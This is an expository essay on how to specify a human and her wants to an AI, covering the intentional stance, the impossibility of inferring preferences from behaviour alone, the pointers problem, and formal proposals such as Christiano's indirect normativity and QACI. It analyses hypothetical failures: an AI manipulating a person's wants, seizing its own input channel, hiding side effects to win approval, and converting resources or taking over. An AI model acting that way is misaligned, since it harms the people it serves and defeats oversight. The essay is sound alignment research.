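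To decide when to ask, an agent needs some measure of how unfamiliar its situation is. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), the agent acts on its own when its situation is close to one it has asked about before, and otherwise asks the mentor. Whether the office AI asks would then depend on how it measures closeness. A mannequin in the user's chair is close to the user if the AI compares outlines, but far from the user if it compares movement over an hour. People may also learn which situations the AI treats as familiar and imitate them. Taylor and colleagues give the example of an army that disguises its tanks once it knows the enemy has a tank detector.

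If the AI is unsure who the user is, it needs to ask someone else. The engineers could answer such questions in advance, while they still control who is in the room, but they would have to think of the relevant cases themselves or let the AI suggest them.

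## Can what a human wants be learned in the same way?

Once the AI has found the right human, it still has to learn what she wants, and engineers can't give it examples of wants as easily as examples of humans. A photograph can show that Anna, the user, is a human and that the figure in a shop window is a mannequin, but if Anna is holding a cup of tea, it doesn't show whether she wanted tea, wanted coffee and pressed the wrong button, or is taking the cup to a colleague. Somebody could label the picture "wants tea", but that would be an interpretation of what she did, and a sharper photograph wouldn't help anyone check it.

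### Treating something as an agent

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that interpretations like this are a method of prediction, which he called the *intentional stance*. *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988) defines it as attributing beliefs and desires to a system, then predicting that it will do what would be rational for an agent that had them. Any system whose behaviour one can predict and explain this way is an intentional system, whatever it is made of.

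Suppose a colleague wants to predict what Anna will do in the office kitchen at four o'clock. He treats her as rational and works out what she ought to believe, given where she is (that there is tea in the cupboard), and what she ought to desire (a hot drink). He concludes that she will open the cupboard. Dennett contrasts this method with the physical stance, in which we predict a system from the laws of physics, and the design stance, in which we assume that a system will do what its maker designed it to do. Most people use the design stance to predict what an alarm clock will do. But the best chess programs of Dennett's time were already too complicated to predict by either method, so a human opponent did better to expect the most rational move.

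In *The intentional stance*, Dennett imagines physicists who could predict Wall Street particle by particle, down to the closing value of the Dow Jones index, without treating anyone there as having beliefs or wants. He thinks they would miss something real. A broker can order the same shares by telephone or in writing, in many different words, and the market will react the same way. Physicists who saw only particles would not know that these different movements have anything in common. Wants can therefore be an objective pattern in the world, even though an observer has to adopt the intentional stance to see them.

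An AI with limited computing power has good reason to represent wants, because they let it predict a lot of behaviour with little computation. But it might find agents at more than one level of description. Anna is fairly predictable, and so is the combination of Anna and her phone, which reminds her when to drink and what to buy. The combination might "want" things that Anna does not.

One reply is that few levels of description are self-contained, meaning that the quantities they track are enough to predict how those quantities change. Engineers describe flowing water by the average density and momentum in each small region because they can predict these averages from the same averages in neighbouring regions. If they also tracked how unevenly the molecules' speeds are spread, they might need more statistics to predict that. If "a human who wants things" is self-contained in the same way,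 it may have few close alternatives. This is plausible but has not yet been shown.

*Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a summary of one of Dennett's chapters for people who work on AI safety, recommends that they stop arguing about whether a system "is an agent" and instead ask how much sense it makes to treat it as one, given the information they have. Some researchers have proposed mathematical measures of this, but we can know that Anna is an agent without knowing what she wants.

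### One cup of tea, three explanations

The intentional stance assumes that the agent is rational, but people often aren't. An AI that learns Anna's wants from her behaviour therefore has to learn both what she wants and how well she pursues it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone can't separate the two.

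They describe a person by a pair (*p*, *R*). The reward function *R* gives each action in each situation a value between −1 and 1. The *planner*, *p*, turns a reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. The AI can observe only the behaviour, π = *p*(*R*).

Suppose that Anna chooses tea whenever somebody offers her tea or coffee. At least three pairs fit:

| Explanation | Value of tea | Value of coffee | How Anna chooses | What a helpful AI would make |
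|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, with reward *R* | 1 | −1 | She takes the drink with the highest value | Tea |
| Anti-rational, with reward −*R* | −1 | 1 | She takes the drink with the lowest value | Coffee |
| Indifferent, with no reward | 0 | 0 | She takes tea whatever the values are | Either |

If Anna is anti-rational, she loves coffee and gets her choice wrong every time. This explanation is absurd, but it predicts her behaviour perfectly. More observation would not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the AI already knows what she would do in every possible situation. Asking her wouldn't help either, because speaking is also behaviour, and an anti-rational Anna who loved coffee would say she preferred tea.

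In science, this kind of ambiguity is usually harmless. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that if two theories of physics make exactly the same predictions, it makes no practical difference which one is used. Here the choice of reward function matters because the AI will act on it. If Anna likes tea and the AI makes her coffee, she ends up 2 units worse off than she could have been, which is the largest possible loss. An AI that tossed a coin would leave her 1 unit worse off on average, whichever drink she preferred. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show more generally that, whatever an AI does, some reward function consistent with the person's behaviour makes its loss at least half of the worst possible loss.

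### Why simplicity doesn't help

Scientists usually deal with such problems by preferring the simplest explanation, and "Anna likes tea" sounds simpler than "Anna likes coffee and always fails to get it". Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, *K*, the length of the shortest program that writes it out. By this measure, the anti-rational pair is hardly more complex than the rational one, because a program can produce it from the rational one by adding two minus signs.

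The indifferent pair does even better. A program that contains any pair that fits Anna's behaviour can obtain π by running the planner on the reward function, so for some small constant *c*₁:

*K*(π) ≤ *K*(*p*, *R*) + *c*₁

A program that contains π can produce the indifferent pair by setting every reward to 0 and having the planner always output π, so the pair's complexity is at most *K*(π) + *c*₂, where *c*₂ is another small constant. The two bounds together show that the indifferent pair is at most *c*₁ + *c*₂ bits more complex than the simplest pair that fits. The same is true of a pair in which Anna is perfectly rational and her only desire is to do exactly what she does.

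The pair that people would consider correct is probably much longer, because it has to record every bias in detail. In one experiment, people changed how much they would pay for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A correct planner would have to include this difference and many others like it. A learner that prefers short programs will therefore tend to conclude that Anna has no biases, either because she wants nothing or because she wants everything she does.

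Armstrong and Mindermann call this last step a conjecture and support it with informal arguments. The result also depends on the programming language, since somebody could design one in which the correct pair can be written as a single character. They show that measures of complexity that include running time have the same problem. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the three standard bad pairs, but probably not others that mix them. These are good reasons to doubt that any general preference for simplicity would work, though the proof doesn't cover every method engineers use to keep machine learning models simple.

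### Assumptions that escape the result

To choose between the pairs, an AI needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions*. These are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and the AI can't derive them from observation alone. People often agree about what someone wants, so they must already share some of these assumptions.

Researchers in *inverse reinforcement learning*, the study of how to infer rewards from behaviour, often assume that people are noisily rational. This means people choose better options more often, with the probability of an action *a* proportional to e^*R*(*a*). If tea is worth 1 to Anna and coffee −1, she picks tea about 88% of the time. If the values are reversed, she picks it about 12% of the time. Each time she picks tea, the odds that she prefers it are therefore multiplied by about 7.4, and five picks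 in a row multiply them by about 22,000. An AI that assumed she was noisily anti-rational, choosing worse options more often, would become equally sure from the same five picks that she prefers coffee.

This assumption fails when people make the same mistake repeatedly. Suppose Anna prefers coffee but thinks the coffee machine is still broken, though somebody repaired it last week. She takes tea every day, and the AI becomes more and more certain that she prefers it. Researchers have built models of people that include particular errors, such as false beliefs or short-sighted planning, but these models work only for the errors that somebody thought to include.

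Some readers of Armstrong's shorter account doubted that the result matters much, because obvious assumptions rule out the absurd explanations. One described going to the kitchen, picking up a knife and making a sandwich. Anyone can reject the theory that he was trying to stab himself and failed. Armstrong agreed that any particular reward function is easy to reject, but thought that a huge number would remain, many simpler than the right one. The reader replied that one such test removes a large share of the bad candidates, and that a few more might be enough.

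The reader seems right about the anti-rational explanation. Nobody would object to building in the assumption that Anna doesn't fail at everything she tries. Milder cases are harder. If she plans to go home at six and is still at her desk at eight, she may love her work or be bad at stopping, and reasonable people could disagree about which.

Outside influence also makes it hard to tell what someone wants. Armstrong imagines a machine that keeps pressing one button until an outsider presses a switch, and then keeps pressing a second button. Someone who knew the machine's complete program could still say that it wants to press the first button and the switch overrides it, that it wants to press the second and the switch frees it to do so, or that the switch changes what it wants. Similarly, if an advert gets Anna to change from tea to coffee, it may have informed her, manipulated her or changed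 her taste. An AI that can choose what Anna sees needs to know which of these it would be doing.

Looking inside the person's head could help. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand, but Bob is betting as if his is stronger. She calls his bet. She may want his money and believe, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may be in love with him, believe, based on his confidence, that she will probably lose, and want to flatter him by letting him win. She would reach the same action through different calculations, so an AI that could read them could tell which she wanted, provided it knew which part of her brain represents the cards and which represents Bob's behaviour. The AI would therefore have to find the right concepts in a brain, much as engineers have to find them in an AI.

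### Can language models supply the assumptions?

The computer scientist Stuart Russell questioned the practical importance of the result with the example of Garry Kasparov, who won a game against the chess computer Deep Blue in 1997. It would be ridiculous to suggest that Kasparov was trying to lose and won by mistake. But a parent playing chess with a young child may well try to lose, and sometimes fail. To tell these cases apart, an AI has to understand things like prize money and parenthood. Language models are trained on an enormous amount of text in which people explain each other's behaviour, so they may have absorbed the normative assumptions that people use.

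The first evidence for this proposal came from a few questions to GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. In one prompt, Kasparov was playing Deep Blue for $700,000 and moved his queen to a square that was not the best. Asked whether he really wanted to win, GPT-3 answered that he definitely did. When the prompt described the same move in a game against his young daughter, GPT-3 answered that he probably cared more about encouraging her than about winning. The answers are sensible, but the test was very easy, because the second prompt had already mentioned that he was trying to encourage her.

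The proposal also drew several objections:

- One reader found that the original GPT-3 gave varied and mostly unhelpful answers to the same prompts. The sensible answers came from a version that OpenAI had trained further on human feedback. Some of the assumptions may therefore have come from whoever gave the feedback.
- Another reader thought that text rarely describes both what somebody did and what they really wanted, and that such descriptions are often incomplete because goals are hard to put into words.
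- If the AI pursues a goal written in words, it has an incentive to shift the words towards meanings that are easier to satisfy. Engineers could use a separate language model to interpret the goal, but the AI might then learn to fool that model.

Later tests were much more demanding. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, compared language models with 1,907 people. GPT-4, a later OpenAI model, did as well as people or better at understanding hints, which requires working out what a speaker wants without being told. It did worse than people at recognising when somebody had said something tactless by accident. Further tests suggested that GPT-4 could make the right inference but tended not to commit to it.

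Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) found a different weakness with *SimpleToM*, a set of very short stories. In one story, Mary takes a can of crisps to a supermarket checkout, and the crisps inside are mouldy. Most models correctly answered that Mary doesn't know about the mould. But GPT-4o correctly predicted what people in the stories would do only about half the time, and correctly judged whether their actions were reasonable only about 15% of the time. When the researchers included its earlier answer in the prompt and told it to reason about what the person knew, it got well over 90% right on both. Current models are much stronger, so these failure rates are probably out of date. But the results still show that a model can have the right information about somebody's mind and not use it to judge their behaviour. An AI needs to make that judgement to separate Anna's mistakes from her wants.

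Armstrong and Mindermann's result probably doesn't stop language models from learning ordinary wants, such as a desire for tea, because it concerns learners that have only behaviour and a preference for simplicity. But the assumptions a model learns from text come from the people who wrote it, and those people don't all agree. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations for the same behaviour.

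### What the wants are about

Suppose the AI has learned exactly what Anna values and how much. Many of these things exist, as far as anyone can tell, only as variables in her world model. Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* explains why this is a problem even when the person is ideally rational and has none of the biases discussed so far.

Wentworth models the person as an agent with a network of variables that represent causes and effects. The person observes some of the variables, but most, *Z*, are latent. Her utility *u*(*Z*) depends mainly on the latent ones, and she chooses the action *a* with the highest expected utility, E[*u*(*Z*) | *a*], according to her own model. For example, Anna wants the people who picked her tea to be paid fairly, though she has never met them and will never find out whether they were. She can care about people she never thinks about, because she can choose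 an action without thinking about most of the world. She only has to compare what her possible actions would change.

This makes her values impossible to read off from her choices. Let *o* be what she observes. We can define a new utility function that depends only on her observations and actions:

*v*(*o*, *a*) = Σ *P*(*z* | *o*, *a*) × *u*(*z*)

An agent that maximised *v* would make the same choices as Anna. Suppose she believes that the pickers received fair pay for 90% of the packets that carry a certain label and 20% of the packets that don't. If she values fair pay at 1 and unfair pay at 0, a packet with the label is worth 0.9 to her and one without it is worth 0.2. Someone who doesn't care about the pickers, but values packets with the label at 0.9 and packets without it at 0.2, would buy the same tea. An AI that attributed those values to Anna could satisfy them by printing labels.

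The hidden genocide in Wentworth's essay has the same structure, since people's rankings depend only on their estimate of how good each world is. (More generally, an AI that searches through many options for those that look good to people may find ones that only look good.)

An obvious fix is to have the AI describe its possible actions and ask people to rank them. Wentworth argues that this would work only if people could predict everything the actions would lead to, had accurate world models, and could fit the actions into those models. The last condition can fail completely. For example, someone who lived before modern science could not usefully rank plans for genetic engineering, because nothing in their world model corresponded to genetic engineering.

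The AI then has to choose between the human's flawed world model and a better one that may have no counterpart for what the human cares about. Natural latents may help, because they would give many human concepts a counterpart in the AI's model, but they can't provide one for things that don't exist, such as ghosts.

### What should the AI do if the models don't match?

Depression is a more realistic example than ghosts. People usually talk about it as a single hidden condition that causes low mood, poor sleep and lack of energy. Many psychologists think it is a set of problems that make each other worse, with no underlying condition. An AI might have a detailed model of those problems and no variable for depression. It could probably treat the problems better than a doctor, but it would first have to know what counts as curing depression. It should not aim to convince patients that they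 are cured. If it adopted the patients' simpler model, it would lose its advantage over the doctor.

One approach is to translate between the two models as faithfully as possible. If no good translation exists, the AI should recognise this and not settle for the least bad one. Another approach is for the AI to use whichever models people believe are good at tracking the things they care about. For example, a patient may trust an excellent psychiatrist to judge how depressed she is better than she can herself, even if she can't follow the psychiatrist's theory. The AI's estimates would have to match the patient's actual condition, as far as people can judge, and not just her opinion of it, because an AI could change her opinion. This approach lets the AI know more than people do, but the result depends on how well people choose which models to trust.

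Other problems remain even if the models match. An AI whose goal is to satisfy Anna's wants might change them into ones that are easier to satisfy. If it served only the wants she has at this moment, it would have no reason to change them, but its goal would shift whenever her wants did.

Readers of Wentworth's essay also disagreed about whether the pointers problem differs from the problem of building a good feedback signal for training. One reader expected an advanced AI to understand English well enough that people could pick out the right variables by describing them. The remaining problem would be motivation, since an alien could agree with you completely about what human happiness is and still not care about it.

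In reply, Wentworth argued that the right variables could exist in the AI's model without anyone knowing which they were or how to connect training to them. Suppose engineers train an AI to get a person to press a button as often as possible, and the person promises to press it in return for the design of a fusion power plant. The AI may understand perfectly what the person wants, but still give them a design with side effects that they won't notice until after pressing the button.

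The reader objected that a pointer would then depend on the kind of mind it is for. For example, a clear sentence would be enough for an alien that already obeys commands, while an alien that learns from rewards would need a few good examples. If an alien could be changed only through brain surgery, somebody would have to identify the right group of neurons. Wentworth thought all these cases involve the same task, which is to specify what people want and nothing else. Getting the alien to follow that specification is a separate task.

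So the disagreement is partly about words. Both sides accept that engineers have to specify the right thing and also get the AI to pursue it. Distinguishing these two problems is still useful because some failures have nothing to do with training. For example, if no variable matches what the person cares about, engineers can't find one by improving the feedback signal.

### An artificial intentional stance

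Another proposal aims to deal with wants and language together by getting the AI to think about humans the way humans think about each other, an approach called the *artificial intentional stance*. The AI would need human concepts for much more than people. To understand "Charlie wants to go to the gym", it has to divide the world into things like gyms as well as people like Charlie.

The scheme trains one model on both sensory data and text. The model learns to convert each into a point in a shared space of internal representations, and to convert those points back into either form. Most of the training uses video alone or text alone, and a smaller number of scenes with written descriptions connects the two. The model learns separate rules for how the world and the text change over time, because sentences follow one another very differently from the way states of the world do. It also has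 to keep track of the world between observations, so that words refer to things in the world and not just to the current image.

Training on text is meant to steer the AI away from alien concepts. An image classifier might recognise dogs by the texture of their fur, and would then fail on hairless dogs and fur coats. The word "dog" appears in so many contexts that a model also trained on text is more likely to learn a concept that covers all dogs and excludes coats. The hope is that "human values" would work in the same way. Engineers would give the AI phrases such as "human values satisfied" and "do the right thing", convert these into a direction in the shared space, and have the AI choose actions that move the world as far as possible in that direction.

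The author presented the scheme as a post-mortem after concluding that it was not good enough. He thought it might help the AI with everyday wants like Charlie's, but doubted that it would model people the way they want to be modeled. For example, Charlie might want the AI to treat his wish to skip the gym as a weakness, but the scheme does not specify whether the AI should.

A reader pointed out that the AI might also take control of its text input and fill it with sentences saying that human values are satisfied. The author replied that the training on unpaired data would work against this, because a world in which machines guard a text channel matches the description "machines are guarding a text channel" much better than "human values are satisfied". The reply is reasonable, but he accepted that with unlimited computing power the model would also learn how the text physically reaches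 it.

The main criticism is that the scheme has no protection against over-optimisation. The AI would learn the direction for "human values satisfied" from descriptions of fairly ordinary situations, then search for the most extreme state of the world in that direction. The scheme works only if small errors in the direction cause small errors in the outcome, and the author had no argument that they would. One reviewer was less worried, reasoning that anyone who understands an instruction knows not to carry it to extremes. That would help an AI that follows instructions as people mean them, but this AI uses its understanding only to turn the instruction into a direction, and then goes as far in that direction as it can.

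## Can a human be specified by recorded data instead of a concept?

Christiano's 2012 proposal is meant to specify a human to an AI without relying on a learned concept of "human" or "want". Engineers would record data from one person, such as Anna, and build the recording into a mathematical definition of the AI's utility. The goal would refer to her through the recording, regardless of how the AI's world model distinguished people from mannequins.

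Christiano didn't think this adequately solved the problem of controlling an AI. He claimed only that it was the first precise goal he knew of that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions. He advised against running an AI with this goal, but hoped that a precise definition would attract precise objections, which it did.

### From a recording to a utility

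The definition has four steps:

1. Engineers record how one person responds to many inputs, for instance with images of her brain activity.
2. They define *H* as the simplest program that fits the recording. This program stands for the person.
3. They define *T*, an idealised computer with unlimited memory and speed, and suppose that *H* can use it for as long as *H* likes.
4. At the end, *H* outputs a number between 0 and 1. This number is the AI's utility, *U*.

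The AI only has to estimate *U*, so nobody has to run *H* or *T*. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) compares *U* to the number of primes below 2^(2^100), which is easy to define but very hard to calculate. Engineers could therefore give this goal to a weak AI, which would improve its estimate as it became more capable.

An AI can affect the simulated Anna's output, even though that output is a fixed mathematical quantity, because she has enough computing power to simulate whole worlds, including ours with the AI in it. She could watch what the AI does, think for a thousand years about whether it was good, and output a number that reflects her verdict. An AI that understood this would try to act in ways she would approve of.

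The second step replaces the concept of a human with recorded data. If the recorded inputs are *x*₁ to *x*ₙ and Anna's responses are *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, then *H* is the shortest program *p* for which *p*(*x*ᵢ) = *y*ᵢ for every *i*. A program could fit the data by storing every response in a table, but it would be about as long as the data. With enough data, a program that works like Anna's brain would be shorter. Suppose the data takes up *D* bits, and a good model of Anna's brain takes 10^15 bits and leaves a tenth of the data unexplained. A program that contains the model and stores the unexplained tenth is 10^15 + *D*/10 bits long, which is shorter than the table once *D* is above about 1.1 × 10^15 bits, or 140 terabytes.

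### Why the simplest program may not be Anna

Unfortunately, other programs may beat the brain model. Christiano (2011), in *Hazards for formal specifications*, had already described several of them the year before.

The first hazard is that the simplest program may describe the whole universe. If the universe is deterministic and its laws and starting state are simple, a short program could simulate all of history, find the laboratory where Anna sat, and read off her responses. Even at a billion bits, it would be a million times shorter than the brain model. It would also fit the data perfectly, because it would reproduce every accident that affected her responses.

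This program would be useless as a definition of Anna. It contains her only as one small part of the universe, and it gives her response to an input by finding the moment when she received that input. She never sat at an unlimited computer, so no such moment exists, and the program would output whatever its rule for reading the laboratory's records produced next.

Penalising programs that take a long time to run could help, but only if the penalty were severe. If a program's weight is inversely proportional to its running time, taking 10^120 steps reduces that weight only as much as adding about 400 bits to the program's length. That is negligible when the programs being compared are a billion bits and 10^15 bits long. A strict limit on the number of steps could exclude simulated universes and still allow simulated brains, but the engineers would then have to trust that the shortest program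 within the limit was a simulated brain.

The second hazard is that another agent could control the result. The program might describe a universe in which an agent with far more computing power than Anna is simulating the experiment on her. This agent can work out what she will say, and if it can also alter her simulated surroundings, it can control what she says without her noticing. If it realises that people will use the results to define an AI's goal, it would have a motive to reproduce every recorded response and change only the final number, which no test against the recording could expose. Arbital's diamond example has a similar problem, in which the most probable cause of the AI's pictures is a distant superintelligence.

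Which program is simplest also depends on the programming language. Pruss (2026) imagines a language in which only fairies have short descriptions, so anyone who considered simpler things more probable would confidently expect fairies. He argues that the right language can't be one that already divides nature correctly, because choosing it would require much of the knowledge that the method is supposed to provide. He thinks that in practice we pretty much have to start with an ordinary human language. This is sensible advice for a scientist, but it would undermine Christiano's purpose, because in a language with a short word for "human", "what this human would say" is a short description, and the AI would again need to know what the word means.

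### Can one simulated person do the job?

Even if *H* really is Anna, she still has to decide what an AI should do with the world, and readers of the proposal doubted that she could. A person locked in a box for life to answer a moral question might become resentful or mentally ill, or give the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that Anna would have unlimited computing power, so she could start by creating a very pleasant environment and some company for herself. But one reader thought the same power would tempt her to put off the work forever. Another pointed out that she would have to create and organise a community while keeping everyone's values, including her own, from drifting.

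She might also make a simple technical mistake, such as starting a program that never ends. The definition could stop any program after a million simulated years, but Christiano wanted her to be able to run calculations of any length eventually. To find our world among the possible ones, she might also have to simulate worlds full of suffering, which a decent person would refuse to do.

*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* objects that engineers would be making ethical decisions that look technical. For example, they would have to decide whether the model of a person can get hungry. Hunger makes people less charitable, but it may also be part of the reason they care about others who suffer. This objection applies less to Christiano's version than to a model that engineers design by hand, because the search for the simplest program determines what *H* contains. The engineers would still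 choose whom to record and in what conditions. If they recorded Anna only after lunch, the data would contain little evidence of how she thinks when hungry.

Her power to search through possible worlds is also dangerous. *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* presents an idea inspired by Christiano's proposal, that some terrible worlds would pass whatever checks people chose in advance. Anyone who searched all possible futures would eventually find these worlds, and anyone who inspected them would be deceived.

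The short post *an argument against indirect normativity* raises an objection involving blackmail and reports that Christiano agreed it was serious. The post withholds the details, which makes the argument hard to assess. One reader replied that the simulated researchers could notice any such problem that people notice now, and could refuse to bargain with anyone until they understood bargaining better. This reader worried more that the AI outside might lose such a bargaining contest and effectively give up on its goal. Another reader thought the danger applied to any AI that reasons about other agents in certain ways, whether or not engineers had specified its goal indirectly.

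### The hash objection

The most important objection is that the AI might not be able to use even a perfect definition. Christiano had argued that the AI could know a good deal about *U* without calculating it. People can't calculate *U* either, but they can be fairly sure that Anna would give a low number to an AI that tortured humans. An AI that could reason as well as people would reach the same conclusion and avoid torture.

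A reader replied with a thought experiment about a *cryptographic hash*, a scrambled code that a computer can easily calculate from a file but can't feasibly turn back into the file. Suppose the engineers replace Anna's brain data with its hash, and make the hash long enough that no other file would produce it. They then add an instruction to the definition to try every possible file until one has this hash, and use that file to find *H*. The definition has unlimited computing power, so it still picks out the same file, and therefore the same *H* and *U*.

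The engineers still know that torture would get a low score, because they remember whose brain they scanned. But an AI that has only the formula sees a string of apparently random digits and can't tell that they relate to a person. So a definition can refer to the right human and still give the AI no guidance. The original brain data is not scrambled, but the reader doubted that an early AI could turn it into a usable model of Anna, even with a hundred times the computing power needed for an ordinary brain emulation.

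Christiano's essay had suggested an easier route. If the AI recognises that humans are good at predicting other humans, it can borrow their methods or ask them what Anna would say. The reader objected that the AI needs a usable model of people before it can borrow their methods. It was also unclear what the AI could ask, or how people could answer, when nobody knows how to express "torture" formally.

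In the discussion, Christiano said the AI only has to realise "basically what is going on" in the definition, which it might do by watching people or asking them. He was less sure whether an AI would draw the right conclusions about a mathematical formula from what it learns about its surroundings, and he thought this needed more work.

An AI trained on a lot of human text could do this far more easily than the AI that Christiano's readers had in mind. Even with the hash, it could read the engineers' notes, learn that the digits came from a scan of Anna, and predict her opinions about torture. But it would have to treat a note about a scanner as evidence about a mathematical formula's value. People make this kind of inference easily, for instance when they trust a calculator, but an AI that considered only what it could prove from the formula would ignore the note.

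Even if the AI eventually understands the formula, it may do harm first. It might convert everything within reach into computers to calculate *U* more accurately, and nobody might be left to benefit by the time it learned what Anna wanted. One reader replied that an AI smart enough to see that it should take over the world could probably also see that it should do so without destroying anything. This reader was more worried that, with a realistic amount of computing power, the AI would not do anything at all.

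### Why Christiano changed the formulation

The 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge defines utility differently. Christiano later explained that the 2012 version aimed to be precise, in the sense that its code would output the utility if run for a very long time. He said the main reason for the change was that an AI capable of gaining power might not be able to reason about such an abstract definition. He was also concerned, though less so, that the definition relied on hypothetical people who were very unlike real ones and might reach bad conclusions.

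The new version relies on predictions that an AI should find easy. Some are simple predictions about people, and the others are predictions about the future that any AI would need to make to gain power. Today's Anna can pass the decision to a person in a possible future, who lives in the real world under the AI's protection and has had more time to think. That person can pass it on again. Each person says only what they want their own future to be like, and the AI looks for a course of action that would give the people in this chain what they want.

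Ideally, nobody in this chain could tell whether the AI would bring their world about or was only considering it. But the simulated Anna of 2012 would immediately know that her situation was hypothetical, because she would have an unlimited computer, which nobody has in reality. Christiano thought this knowledge might change a person's moral views.

The reader who had raised the hash objection also objected to the new version, arguing that a chain of delegation might end with a person in a very unlikely world, and that an AI can gain power without predicting such worlds well. Christiano replied that he wanted the people in the chain to be very similar to those who would really exist, and that the AI wouldn't have to predict their exact words.

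Christiano conceded a different problem, which he did not think the strongest form of the proposal could avoid. Someone late in the chain may realise that an earlier decision was a mistake. If they say so, the AI will choose a different future and they will never exist, so they have a reason to keep quiet.

The new version also loses the main advantage of the old one, which did not need a concept of a human. The AI has to answer questions about people truthfully, so the engineers need a reporter that translates what the AI knows and does not just simulate what a human would conclude. The goal is easier for an AI to understand, but the engineers have to solve the problem that the recorded data was supposed to avoid.

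### Finding a block of data instead of a brain

QACI (question-answer counterfactual interval) keeps the formal approach but refers to a person through two blocks of data on a computer, one she received and one she sent, instead of building a model of a brain. Leake and Persson, of the research group Orthogonal, set out the mathematics in 2023.

For example, a simple program generates a long random file, called the question, and sends it to Anna's computer one morning. She opens the file, thinks for a day and sends back an answer. The rest of the AI does nothing until her answer arrives, then starts up with a goal based on what she would have answered if the file had contained something else.

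The random file only marks a place in the world where a different question could go, such as "What utility function represents human values?" Anna can't answer that in a day, so her answer can become the next question, and another hypothetical Anna spends a day improving it. This continues until one of them begins her answer with an agreed phrase to show that the work is finished. A thousand of these days would be almost three years of work. In Leake and Persson's version, the final answer is a piece of mathematics that gives each of the AI's possible actions a score between 0 and 1, and the AI tries to choose an action with a high score.

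To make this precise, the formula has to find the question in the world. It starts from every universe that a computer could simulate, and gives more weight to those with simple starting states. The universe program that spoiled Christiano's *H* is therefore part of the design. The formula then considers pairs of programs, *f* and *g*:

- *f* takes the state of the world, ω, and splits it into the block of data *b* and everything else, τ. So *f*(ω) = (*b*, τ).
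- *g* puts a different block *b*′ of the same length in its place and returns the altered world. So *g*(*b*′, τ) = ω′.

Applying *f* to the altered world must give back *b*′ and τ. The formula gives a pair more weight if it is simple and runs quickly, and if ω′ shares much of its past with ω:

weight ∝ simplicity of (*f*, *g*) × shared past of ω and ω′ ÷ running time

The shared past matters because *g* could otherwise produce a world in which the file says the right thing but Anna was never born.

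The formula finds the answer in a similar way, by looking in the future of the altered world. Each answer comes with a signature, a hash calculated from the answer and the question together, so that an old answer to a different question doesn't count. Leake and Persson provisionally make the signature 2^31 bits long, or about 268 megabytes. The hash also has to take a lot of computation. Otherwise, *f* could calculate it and "find" any answer in a world where Anna never wrote one. Leake and Persson have not yet worked out a formal way to check that *f* isn't doing this.

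### How long must the block be?

A block of data can identify a place only if it does not also appear elsewhere by chance. Suppose a block could begin at any of 10^80 atoms and be encoded in any of 10^10 ways, which gives 10^90 candidates. Each candidate matches a random block of *n* bits with probability 2^−*n*, so the expected number of accidental matches is 10^90 × 2^−*n*, or about 2^(299 − *n*).

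| Length of block | Expected accidental matches |
|---|---|
| 200 bits | 2^99, or about 6 × 10^29 |
| 299 bits | about 1 |
| 320 bits | 2^−21, or about one in two million |
| 1,000 bits | 2^−701, or about 10^−211 |

A 200-bit block would be far too short, but 1,000 bits, about the length of a short text message, would be more than enough. If the estimate of 10^90 is a billion times too low, the block needs only 30 more bits.

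A long block also prevents another kind of false match, in which *f* contains a copy of the block and outputs it without reading it from the world. Pointing to one of 10^90 candidates takes about 299 bits, while storing an *n*-bit block takes *n* bits. Storing a 200-bit block is therefore simpler than finding it, but storing a 1,000-bit block takes about 701 bits more than finding it, so the formula would favour a program that finds the block in the world.

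### Copies and hostile simulations

A long enough block rules out coincidental matches, but no length rules out copies, because every copy matches all the bits. The question exists on the machine that generated it, on Anna's disk, in her computer's memory and probably in a backup. These copies are not interchangeable. If *g* changes only Friday's backup, Anna will already have read the original question, so her answer will stay the same.

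An attacker who obtained the file could make things worse by creating a trillion copies and putting their own answer next to each. If the formula gave every copy the same weight, Anna's answer would hardly count.

Leake and Persson use time to deal with this. For each pair of programs, the formula picks the matching state of the world with the most weight, which they intend to be the closest in time. They also have the engineers record two large sets of observations, one before generating the question and one after generating it but before starting the AI. The formula requires the question to come between the two sets. This seems a good defence against anyone who copies the file later.

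It is a weaker defence against someone who simulates the whole episode. A powerful civilisation, perhaps in a different universe, could simulate the first observations, the question and the second observations in the right order, and replace Anna with someone who gives the answers it wants. Like the agent in Christiano's second hazard, it would match all the data. Its influence would depend on how simply its version could be described. If the simulated question took 20 fewer bits to describe than the real one, it would get about a million times the weight, other things being equal.

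Leake and Persson worry about these "hijacked" simulations. They considered having the formula return a utility function over worlds instead of scores for actions. An AI might then disregard the possibility of being in such a simulation, because it could influence little of the future from there. But they didn't know how to make this work or whether it would help. Nobody has shown whether such civilisations would dominate the formula, and nothing else in the formula distinguishes Anna from a good imitation.

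### What QACI avoids and what it needs

QACI refers to Anna as whatever turned the question into the answer, without using a concept of a human. The engineers can therefore use ordinary means, such as locking the door and watching her work, to make sure that the right person was there. They have to do this for only one day, before the AI starts, and the AI can't manipulate her because she has already sent her answer. PreDCA, a scheme that partly inspired QACI, instead tries to work out mathematically who the user is and what she wants. QACI doesn't need a concept of a computer either, because *f* can read the block from anything that stores it.

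An AI with this goal would probably still use a concept of a human to predict what Anna would say. But if the concept were slightly wrong, the AI would have a reason to correct it, because a better concept would improve its estimate of the score. An AI whose goal was defined directly by the flawed concept would have no such reason.

QACI needs a way to weight possible universes, and ours must get enough weight for the formula to find it. Leake and Persson describe the universes with a universal quantum computer because an ordinary computer might take exponentially longer to simulate our physics. They still have to pick a language in which to measure simplicity, so Pruss's problem remains.

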